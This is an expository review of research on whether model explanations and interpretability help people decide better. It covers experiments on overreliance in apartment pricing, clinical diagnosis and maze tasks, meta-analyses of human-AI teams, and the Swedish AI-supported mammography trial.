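A loan officer may understand exactly how a scorecard works and still trust it when it is wrong. Researchers therefore usually test explanations by measuring whether people can predict a model's output, whether they follow the model when it is right, and whether they notice when it is wrong. A model or explanation that helps with one of these may not help with the others.

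### Is a simple model easier to use?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Most had help from a linear model, and the researchers varied only how they presented it. Some participants saw a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. The model either showed its weights or was a black box. Apart from one unusual apartment, the predictions were the same in every version, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

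In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then estimated the prices of twelve more. For each of the twelve, participants who had a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. People who could see the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing their model's predictions, but they followed it no more closely than other people followed the eight-input black box. Following it more closely would have improved their estimates for ordinary apartments, because the model was more accurate than the participants on those.

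The experiment also tested whether people could catch a mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the model's weights had the information they needed to spot this, but their own estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of people who saw a black box. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results.

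In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated all the prices before they met the model. This allowed the researchers to calculate the *weight of advice*:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. The average weight people gave the prediction did not differ significantly between the clear two-input model and the eight-input black box. This time, people who saw the model's weights were no worse at correcting the overpriced apartment. Having to estimate the price first may have made them look at the apartment more carefully.

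Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the clear model's weights overloaded people with information and drew their attention away from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment supported that explanation. Some of its 800 participants saw a message in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who didn't see the message, people with the clear model again stayed closer to the inflated price than people with the black box. Among those who did, the two models gave similar results.

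These results come from one kind of model and from people who do not appraise property for a living. Transparency did help the researchers, who designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing from the weights that the model would overprice it. A developer with time to study a model may therefore benefit from transparency even if a user making one decision after another does not.

### Measuring explainability with people

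In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) measured how explainable different models are, whereas studies of the trade-off often assume that a decision tree is explainable and a random forest is not. They used two public policy problems. The first was to predict which Portuguese pupils would fail their final year, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The second was to predict which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect.

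They assumed that the school could tutor a quarter of its pupils and that the assessors could visit a quarter of the houses. They therefore measured the share of all predictions that were correct and the *precision* in the top-scoring quarter, which is the share of pupils or houses in that quarter that really were failing or expensive.

| Problem | Measure | Best black box | Best interpretable model |
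|---|---|---|---|
| Failing pupils | Share correct | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Failing pupils | Precision in top quarter | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Expensive houses | Share correct | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Expensive houses | Precision in top quarter | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The accuracy gap for houses is thus one point or seven, depending on the measure.

To measure explainability, Bell and colleagues recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. Each person used a black box model, which was a random forest with or without SHAP values, and an interpretable model, which was either a decision tree with its diagram or a linear regression with its formula. Participants predicted the model's output for a pupil or house and named the input that had the most influence on the model's output overall. They also rated how well they understood the system and how confusing it was.

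People did not do significantly better with interpretable models than with black boxes on either task. They were best at predicting a model's output when it was a black box, shown without SHAP values for the predictions about pupils and with them for those about houses. They were worst at naming the most important input when the model was a decision tree. Many chose the question at the top of the diagram or one near the bottom, although the instructions had told them which inputs mattered most. Participants also rated the interpretable systems as more confusing.

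Bell and colleagues conclude that accuracy and explainability are not simply opposed, and their data support that. But the study is weak evidence that black boxes are easy to understand. Everyone, including people given a black box with no other explanation, received a short summary of which inputs mattered most overall, so the study compares that summary alone with the summary plus a diagram or formula. Some participants also misread the second task and named the input that mattered most for the case in front of them. The random forests that people used were not the most accurate black boxes, and their precision (0.70 for pupils and 0.78 for houses) was no higher than that of the better interpretable model in the same test.

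Confusion may explain why extra detail can fail. In about a third of cases, participants said that the system had confused them. In the education study, confused participants did much worse at predicting the output, except with the bare black box, but that group had only 14 people. Participants who were not confused did best, and the extra information seemed to help them. A diagram may therefore help trained users but hinder people who have never seen one.

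### When do users choose the less accurate model?

Many people prefer readable models, whether or not they use them well. Hammann and Wouters (2025), in *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, asked 40 cost experts at a German carmaker to choose a model for predicting what a car would cost to make after a design change. The experts saw how accurate each model had been on the company's own data and rated its explainability from 1 to 7.

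| Model | How it works | Average error (normalised) | Explainability rating | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case-based reasoning | Finds similar past products | 13.8 | 6.7 | 27% |
| Linear regression | Adds up weighted inputs | 11.0 | 6.1 | 47% |
| Boosted regression | Combines many simple models | 8.8 | 2.7 | 26% |

The experts chose the most accurate model only about a quarter of the time, although its error was a fifth lower than linear regression's.

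Each expert made the choice in 16 scenarios and rated the relative importance of explainability and accuracy on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 meant that explainability mattered most. The average rating was 5.7, close to the middle of the scale, but ratings varied with the situation. They were about 0.9 points higher when the car was 20% over its target cost than when it was 5% over, about 0.9 points higher early in development than late, and 0.4 points higher when the project was unpredictable.

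Hammann and Wouters argue that uncertainty makes people want to question a model. If a car is 20% over budget, managers will demand reasons and the team must find savings, and the exact size of the overrun hardly affects what they do next. If the car is close to its target, a small error can change whether the team thinks it has met the target, so accuracy matters more.

The experts made these choices in described scenarios at one company, and most of them knew little about machine learning. The options also left out GAMs, which might have been more accurate than linear regression while staying readable. The study did not test whether the experts would have made better decisions with the models they preferred. It does identify a problem that accuracy figures leave out, because a company gains nothing from a more accurate model if its experts refuse to use it.

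### Overreliance and underreliance

*Overreliance* means following a system's output when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting it when it is right. Both can make a person working with the system less accurate than the system alone.

Suppose a bank's model is right with probability *a*. A loan officer accepts its advice with probability *r* when it is right, and replaces it with the right answer with probability *c* when it is wrong. Then

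accuracy of officer and model together = a × r + (1 − a) × c.

If the model is right 90% of the time, and the officer accepts 95% of its right answers and corrects 30% of its wrong ones, the officer's final decisions are right 88.5% of the time. The officer gains 3 percentage points by correcting mistakes but loses 4.5 by overruling right answers. Because right answers are nine times as common as wrong ones, the officer would have to correct 45% of the mistakes to match the model.

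Now suppose an explanation only makes the officer more inclined to agree with the model. The officer accepts 98% of the right answers but corrects only 10% of the wrong ones. Joint accuracy rises to 89.2%, so the explanation would look like a success in a study that compared only the two joint results. Yet the officer now catches a third as many mistakes as before, and the bank would still be better off with the model alone.

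Both kinds of error are common in experiments. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% with advice from a system that was 86% accurate. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their first answer 72% of the time.

Buijsman also describes a study by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates. Recruiters helped by a system with 85% accuracy did worse than those helped by one with 75% accuracy, apparently because they put in less effort. Telling people how accurate a system is does not solve the problem either. In another study, people agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and still agreed 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate.

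### Do explanations improve joint decisions?

Many studies have reported that people decide better when a model explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the model in these studies was usually much better at the task than the people, and would have done better alone than they did with its help.

| Task | Measure | People alone | Model alone | People with explained advice |
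|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Accuracy | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Guessing someone's income bracket | Accuracy | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting low blood oxygen | AUC | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Estimating house prices | Average error | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

In such cases an explanation can raise accuracy by making people follow the model more often, as in the example of the loan officer. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good, so that people would gain little by blindly agreeing with it. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. The workers judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive, or answered 20 questions from a preparation book for the US law school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law school questions.

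Some workers saw only the model's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words or phrases that supported the answer, chosen by either LIME or one of the researchers. For law school questions, it was a short written argument. All workers learned after each question whether they had been right, and earned a bonus for accuracy.

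On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. On all three tasks, people and the model did better together than either did alone, but explanations did not significantly improve results over showing the model's confidence. Explanations written or selected by hand did no better.

The average combines two opposite effects. For beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% on the cases the model got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were obvious to a human reader, and that workers therefore learned to trust the model less.

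The law school questions show how fluent text can mislead. The preparation book explained only the correct answers, and one researcher shortened each explanation to at most two sentences. The researchers then wrote equally short arguments for the wrong answers, in the same tone. When the model chose a wrong answer, workers who saw the argument for it did worse than workers who saw only the model's confidence. Language models can now produce many plausible arguments, and the experiment gives reason to expect that well-written arguments for wrong answers will persuade some readers. It does not show how large the effect is for today's models, which write longer answers and can respond to questions.

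Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people explanations for the model's two most likely answers when its confidence was low. People agreed with the model less often in those cases, as intended, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. A person who doubts the model still has to work out the right answer.

### Explanations for clinicians

A large experiment with clinicians found a problem similar to the one among crowd workers judging beer reviews. In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Jabbour and colleagues showed hospital clinicians in 13 US states descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without, The Hospitalist reported. The explanations were heatmaps,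 according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

Clinicians without any help were right about 73% of the time. The next table applies the changes that Healthcare Dive reported to that baseline.

| Help from the model | Change in points | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 73.0% |
| Standard model | +2.9 | 75.9% |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 | 77.4% |
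| Systematically biased model | −11.3 | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.0 | 64.0% |

The harm from the biased model was nearly four times the benefit from the standard model. Explanations recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, a difference that was not statistically significant. A hospital that relied on doctors to spot a faulty model from its heatmaps would therefore have little protection. This fits the earlier evidence that a heatmap at best shows which region of an image a network used, but not how it used that region.

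Smaller studies have had mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without a model, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not significant, and since the surgeons saw the three versions in sequence, some of it could have come from looking at the same scan again. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

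*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a more favorable result, but the clinicians in that study only ever received correct advice. With *a* = 1 in the formula above, anything that makes people agree more with the advice will raise accuracy, so the design could not detect overreliance.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with models. Most reported benefits, particularly in interpreting diagnostic tests, but the studies usually measured performance on a short task and seldom tracked what happened to patients.

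### The average over many experiments

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, a system alone and the two together. Because the experiments used different measures, Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A *g* of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

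| Comparison | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the system | +0.46 |
| The same, where the system was better than people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with a system's help, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The last two rows suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule a system. In one set of experiments, a system was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the system, which was still less accurate than the system alone. On birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the system, which was more accurate than either alone.

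Neither giving explanations nor showing the system's confidence made a significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to both. That may go too far, since the results varied greatly between experiments, and an average over highlighted words, heatmaps and written arguments can hide a type of explanation that works. Most of the experiments also predate the wide use of language models. In the few tasks where people created something, such as text or images, the person and system together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = +0.19), though this could be due to chance.

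### When checking is cheaper than redoing

One kind of explanation has reduced overreliance on AI in experiments. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, start from the idea that people weigh the effort of checking an AI system's answer against the benefit of being right. If reading an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, they may skip both and accept the answer. In earlier experiments, for example, people answered questions about a passage using a written explanation that took about as much work to read as the passage.

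Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated system named one exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people achieved alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the system's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the system was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

In the first of five studies, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In 50-by-50 mazes, which were hard to solve alone, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. Two further studies varied how hard the explanation was to check. A list of directions ("left, up, right, up") takes more effort than a highlighted line, and a line that changes colour after crossing a wall takes less. Explanations reduced overreliance more when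 they were easier to check. In a fourth study, people also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for being right.

This is good evidence that explanations can work, but in many tasks an explanation can't prove the answer right, as a maze route does when it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. SHAP values may correctly show that late payments added 12 points to an applicant's predicted risk, and the applicant may still repay. The officer can check the arithmetic but has no quick way to tell whether the prediction is right.

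The result therefore applies best where an explanation contains evidence that settles the question, such as a step-by-step solution to a mathematics problem or the sentence in a contract that answers a query. Kirchner and colleagues trained a language model to write solutions that were meant to contain such evidence. An explanation of a prediction about the future rarely contains it, because the evidence does not exist yet.

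### Thinking first and learning from results

Designers can also change when people see the advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise an experiment on *cognitive forcing*, which means making people think before they can rely on a system, for instance by having them wait for its explanation. This reduced overreliance but also made people less willing to accept correct advice. In the loan officer's terms, *c* rose while *r* fell, so the benefit depends on how often the system is wrong. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its design by user satisfaction might pick the wrong one.

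In the apartment experiments, simply asking people for an estimate before showing them the model, or warning them that a case was unusual, was enough to remove the disadvantage of the clear model. Unlike a warning, asking for an estimate first doesn't require anyone to anticipate the kind of case that the model gets wrong.

Another possibility is that most experiments give people no chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had analysed. The typical study had one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants were right. Only ten papers included such feedback.

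Berger and colleagues again compared people working with a system against whichever of the two did better alone. With explanations but no feedback, *g* was −0.31. With both, it was +0.30, though plausible values ranged from −0.18 to +0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. One interpretation is that people learn from explanations what the system relies on, and from feedback when that leads to errors.

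The positive figure comes from only 24 results, and none of the studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. It also does not show that explanations add anything once people have feedback. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, everyone received feedback, and all the combinations of person and model did better than either alone, by about as much without explanations as with them.

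Feedback is also much easier to give in a laboratory than in a bank. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Berger and colleagues note that late or noisy feedback can obstruct learning, so an explanation that helps a doctor who sees test results the next day could be useless to a loan officer.

### What crowd workers can and cannot show

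Much of this evidence comes from crowd workers. Researchers can recruit thousands of them and randomly assign them to conditions, which makes small effects easier to detect. But a crowd worker who accepts a wrong answer loses a few cents, while a doctor who does so may harm a patient. People in the maze experiments checked more carefully when they earned more for being right, so studies with low stakes probably overstate overreliance.

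Crowd workers also lack the knowledge that might let an expert recognise a bad explanation. A property valuer would be quicker than most people to question a price that rises by $350,000 per bathroom. Researchers keep the tasks manageable by choosing ones that need little training, such as mazes and product reviews, so expertise makes little difference.

But experts can have the same problems. Heatmaps did not stop a biased model from misleading clinicians, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant. In Dell'Acqua's study, experienced recruiters did better than others when the system was poor and worse when it was good, because they were more likely to follow their own judgement. Experience therefore seems to reduce overreliance partly by making people more likely to ignore good advice from the system.

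Some experiments may also make people look worse at using explanations than they are. Berger and colleagues cite Hullman and co-authors, who argue that many studies give participants too little information for even a perfectly rational person to identify the right answer. For example, seeing that a model relied on an applicant's debt is little help to someone who does not know how often the model is wrong when it does so.

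A bank can avoid most of these problems by testing its own officers on old loans whose outcomes it knows. The test would need to include loans the model got wrong, compare explanations with a simple display of the model's confidence, and count separately how often officers accept good advice and correct bad advice. Even then, it would cover only applicants the bank had approved.

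## Can testing take the place of explanation?

Since explanations often fail to improve decisions, a hospital or bank might do without them and rely on tests of how well its system works. Doctors already prescribe drugs on this basis. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

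### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used this practice to defend opaque medical AI. In Buijsman's summary, London argues that doctors have often lacked a theory of why their treatments work, so it makes little sense to hold AI to a higher standard. A hospital that chooses a readable but less accurate model will miss more diseases and send more patients for unnecessary tests.

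Plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed removing more tissue made recurrence less likely, until clinical trials showed this was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to help prevent cancer, but researchers stopped one trial early because participants who took high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had more lung cancer, and died at a higher rate, than those who did not.

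Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, makes the same comparison with drugs in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021). Shah also describes a model that predicts which hospital patients are about to die, partly from signs such as a visit by a priest. Doctors might distrust the model because a priest's visit does not cause death. But if nine of its last ten predictions were right, the hospital needs no explanation to use the model for deciding when to call the family.

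Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar conclusion in 2021, based on the weaknesses of explanation methods. They argued that the methods available at the time could not reassure a doctor about a decision on a single patient, and that hospitals should instead insist on rigorous validation, including tests on patients from other places. They still thought explanations were useful for studying how a system behaves in general.

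London's argument applies only where the opaque system is more accurate. On many noisy tabular datasets, a good GAM is almost as accurate as the best black box, so a hospital loses little accuracy by choosing it. A more accurate system also helps nobody if doctors refuse to use it. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, a reply to the charge that favouring interpretability is a "lethal prejudice", argues that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and that designers should take this preference into account.

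The comparison with drugs also sets a high standard for testing, because a drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug. Most tests of models measure only how often the outputs match old records.

### Reliability and belief

Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that a doctor can be justified in believing a diagnosis even when nobody can follow how the system reached it. Their view, *computational reliabilism*, is that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time.

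A process needs more than a good test score to be reliable in this sense. Durán also considers how developers specified, coded and maintained the system, and whether it fits what experts know. In Buijsman's example, a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces might score well on a test but would still fail this standard, because experts do not regard facial structure as a reliable sign of criminality.

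Durán and Jongsma also argue that explaining a black box only shifts the problem of trust to the explanation. If a hospital adds a program that draws a heatmap for each diagnosis, the doctor has to trust that the heatmap describes the network correctly, and the program that drew it is opaque too. The tests of saliency maps showed that this is a fair warning about post-hoc explanations. It applies less to a points score, because the calculation is the explanation and there is no second program to trust.

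They limit their claim to belief. A doctor may be justified in believing that a tumour is malignant without being justified in operating, because that decision also depends on the patient's wishes and the risks of surgery.

People also often want to look inside a model to find out whether it discriminates. According to Buijsman, Krishnan argued in 2020 that the distribution of outcomes is enough to identify bias, and that developers can correct it without making the model explainable. Suppose a hospital looks back at 500 men and 500 women who had heart attacks, and finds that its system had flagged 450 of the men and 400 of the women. The hospital doesn't need to know how the system works to see that it missed 10% of the men and 20% of the women.

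### A randomised trial of breast screening

In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read each mammogram. Researchers in southwest Sweden compared this practice with one in which Transpara, a commercial neural network, helped to decide how many radiologists would read each examination. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure:

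1. Transpara rated each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer, with about a tenth of examinations at each level.
2. One radiologist read examinations rated 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those rated 10.
3. The radiologists saw the rating of every examination. For those rated 8 to 10, they first read the images without help and then saw marks on the regions that Transpara had found suspicious.
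4. The researchers told them to call back women in the top 1% of risk for further tests, unless the alarm was obviously false.

The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two procedures and excluded 19 from the analysis. The table combines the latest results, from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), with counts from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

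| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

*Interval cancers* are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. *Sensitivity* is the number of cancers screening found divided by the total of those and the interval cancers, so with AI it is 338 / (338 + 82), or 80.5%. *Specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared.

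The trial's main aim was to show that the AI procedure would not lead to over 20% more interval cancers than standard reading. It led to 12% fewer, but the plausible range ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore narrowly met its aim but did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* nevertheless reported a 12% reduction.

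The evidence for the other benefits is stronger. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, with no significant increase in false alarms. Of the extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Some of the 76 might have been found at the next screening anyway or might never have caused harm, which would help explain why interval cancers fell by only about 11.

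This is good evidence for London's position, because Transpara gave the radiologists a rating and some marked locations but no reasons. The marks may have mattered, though, because a radiologist can look at a marked location and judge it, much as people in the maze experiments could check a highlighted route. The trial tested the ratings, the marks and the new division of work together, so its results do not show whether the ratings alone would have been enough.

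Other studies suggest that a rating alone could mislead. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the earlier scans of 46 interval cancers. An AI model had marked the right place in 16 and the wrong place in 11. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that another system flagged 25% of future interval cancers, but located the precise lesion in only 58% of those. A test that counts only whether the system flagged the woman would treat all of these as successes, but a radiologist who checks the wrong spot may find nothing and clear her.

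### What a good test score can hide

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a readable set of rules learned from the same records included the surprising rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. Caruana and colleagues described the case in 2015.

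The rule accurately described the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this treatment brought their death rate below that of other patients. The neural network had presumably learned the same pattern, and nobody could check what else it had learned. The researchers decided that the network was too risky to use on patients.

An ordinary test would not have revealed the danger. Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they receive intensive care, and 15% would die without it. A model that gives them a 5% risk will be accurate on held-out records, because the patients in those records received intensive care too. If the hospital then uses the model to send such patients home, three times as many will die.

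The model's prediction is right for patients who receive the usual care, but the hospital needs to know what would happen without that care. The asthma rule is therefore dangerous if the hospital uses it to withhold intensive care, because that care is the reason for the low death rate. Using the priest's visit to decide when to call the family does not carry this danger, since the call does not change whether the patient dies.

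The readable rules helped because the fault involved an input with a plain name and their readers knew some medicine. Readability did not have to reduce accuracy much either. Caruana and colleagues later trained a GA2M on pneumonia data that was about as accurate as the best black boxes they tried, and doctors could see its asthma term and correct it.

A fault in an image model can be harder to see. Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 chest X-rays, and 40% of those from A show pneumonia but only 2% of those from B. A network could learn to recognise the hospital and rate every image from A as riskier than every image from B. It would have an AUC of 0.79 on new images from both hospitals combined, but it would do no better than guessing within either hospital.

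Zech and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks can pick up this kind of clue. Theirs could identify almost perfectly which hospital system a chest X-ray came from. A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from two hospital systems had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two, but only 0.815 on images from a third. Testing on the third system's images was enough to reveal that something was wrong. Heatmaps then helped find the cause by highlighting the corners of the images, where technicians often place markers.

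Grote and Buchholz say in *Shaking up the dogma* that a test guarantees a model's accuracy only if there are enough data and they represent the setting where people will use the model.

Errors in the data can affect the test as well as the training. Rudin's team faced this problem when predicting manhole fires and explosions on New York City's electrical grid from trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and records of underground equipment that went back to the 1880s. Because the team used logistic regression, it could discuss its model with the power company's engineers, whose comments helped it correct the data and define the problem better. A test on the uncorrected data might have missed these errors, because the test cases could contain them too.

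Rudin credits the readable model with the improvement in accuracy. But the project had no comparison group, so engineers might have found some of the same errors by simply reviewing the data.

### The accuracy of the decision

Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter, but argues that London and others measure the wrong ones. In high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, and the reliance experiments showed that people using a more accurate system do not always decide better.

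Breast screening has the same problem. According to Medical Device Network, the Swedish researchers think that showing radiologists the risk rating introduces a "beneficial bias", which may reduce false alarms in low-risk examinations and missed cancers in high-risk ones. But the same influence does harm when the rating is wrong. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer.

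Buijsman's second objection is that opaque systems make mistakes harder to correct. Someone who disputes a decision may agree with all the facts and object only to how the system weighed them, which is difficult if nobody knows how it weighed them. Developers also need to know why an error happened so they can prevent similar ones. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light, the cause was easy to guess from the colour and shape, but the causes of many other errors are less obvious.

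Buijsman admits that even a correct diagnosis may not help much, because developers can often fix a network only by retraining it on different data. The argument also doesn't show that today's explanations solve the problem, since common methods such as feature attributions have done little to improve how people rely on AI systems. Buijsman also concedes that if people make better decisions with an opaque system despite these difficulties, outcomes give no reason to reject it.

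The Swedish trial meets that condition for screening, because it measured the results of radiologists working with the system. Buijsman's first objection is therefore a reason to distrust accuracy figures for a system on its own, but not trials of this kind. Such trials are rare, and Allegretto reported in early 2026 that the Swedish one was still the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening with published results.

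Another way to avoid the reliance problem is to give the system a task that doesn't require anyone to accept or reject its verdict. Buijsman cites a system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that suggests possible diagnoses and further tests. The doctor then diagnoses the patient from test results that doctors already understand. In another Swedish screening trial, one radiologist and an AI system read each mammogram independently, and an alarm from either could lead to further examination.

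Even when the AI reads mammograms independently, radiologists still judge which women to call back. Karin Dembrower, who led that second trial, and her co-authors found that radiologists called back fewer women based on the AI's findings than based on their colleagues' findings, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*. They warn that radiologists may be calling back too few of the women the AI flags.

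### Comparing the checks

The pneumonia and X-ray cases give two faults against which to compare the main kinds of check.

| Check | Would it reveal the asthma fault? | Would it reveal the hospital fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out records from the same hospitals | No | No |
| Accuracy on records from other hospitals | Not if they also give asthma patients intensive care | Probably |
| Randomised trial of decisions made with the model | Yes, with enough asthma patients | Only if the trial includes new hospitals |
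| Monitoring after release | Yes, but only after patients have died | Yes, once a new hospital uses the model |
| Audit of outcomes by group | Only once the model affects care, and if the auditor looks at asthma | Yes, if the auditor looks at each hospital separately |
| Abstention when the model is uncertain | No, if the model is confident | No, if the model is confident |

A randomised trial is the best way to learn how a system affects outcomes on average, but it gives little information about small groups. In the Swedish trial, a group that made up 2% of the women would have had about two interval cancers under each procedure, so the trial could not have distinguished even a doubled rate from chance. The trial also tested only one way of using AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, combined the trial's detection rate with those of two other prospective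 studies and got an average increase of 13%, but advised readers not to use that figure because the studies had tested different uses of AI. In one of them, AI replaced a radiologist, and in another it helped a radiologist who was reading alone.

Trials are also slow. The Swedish researchers, who tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara, enrolled their first women in April 2021 and published the interval cancer results in January 2026. By then US regulators had cleared a later version. A hospital that buys the current software has to either assume the changes did no harm or check for itself.

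Monitoring can fill part of that gap. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* summarises results from routine use in two countries. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings after AI came into use, while false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and about the same share of women were called back. These figures suggest that the benefit extends beyond one Swedish centre, but the women were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the benefit.

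Monitoring works best when outcomes are known quickly. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but those running a screening programme wait two years to count its interval cancers. Even once outcomes are known, a rising error rate does not show what caused it. Lundberg and colleagues needed explanations to find the cause in their hospital model.

An audit of outcomes is cheap, and it can find discrimination that nobody intended, as Krishnan argues. But it depends on records. The Swedish researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity, so nobody can use the trial to check whether the system works equally well for all ethnic groups. A bank has repayment records only for the borrowers it approved, so those records may not reveal that its model wrongly refuses people from one district.

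An auditor must also think of the right comparison. Few people would have thought to check whether a pneumonia model underestimated the danger of asthma. The researchers checked because they had read the rule. A readable model can therefore help auditors decide what to test. Feature attributions can do the same for a black box, and a misleading attribution does less harm here than in a letter to a patient, because the test will show whether the suspicion was right.

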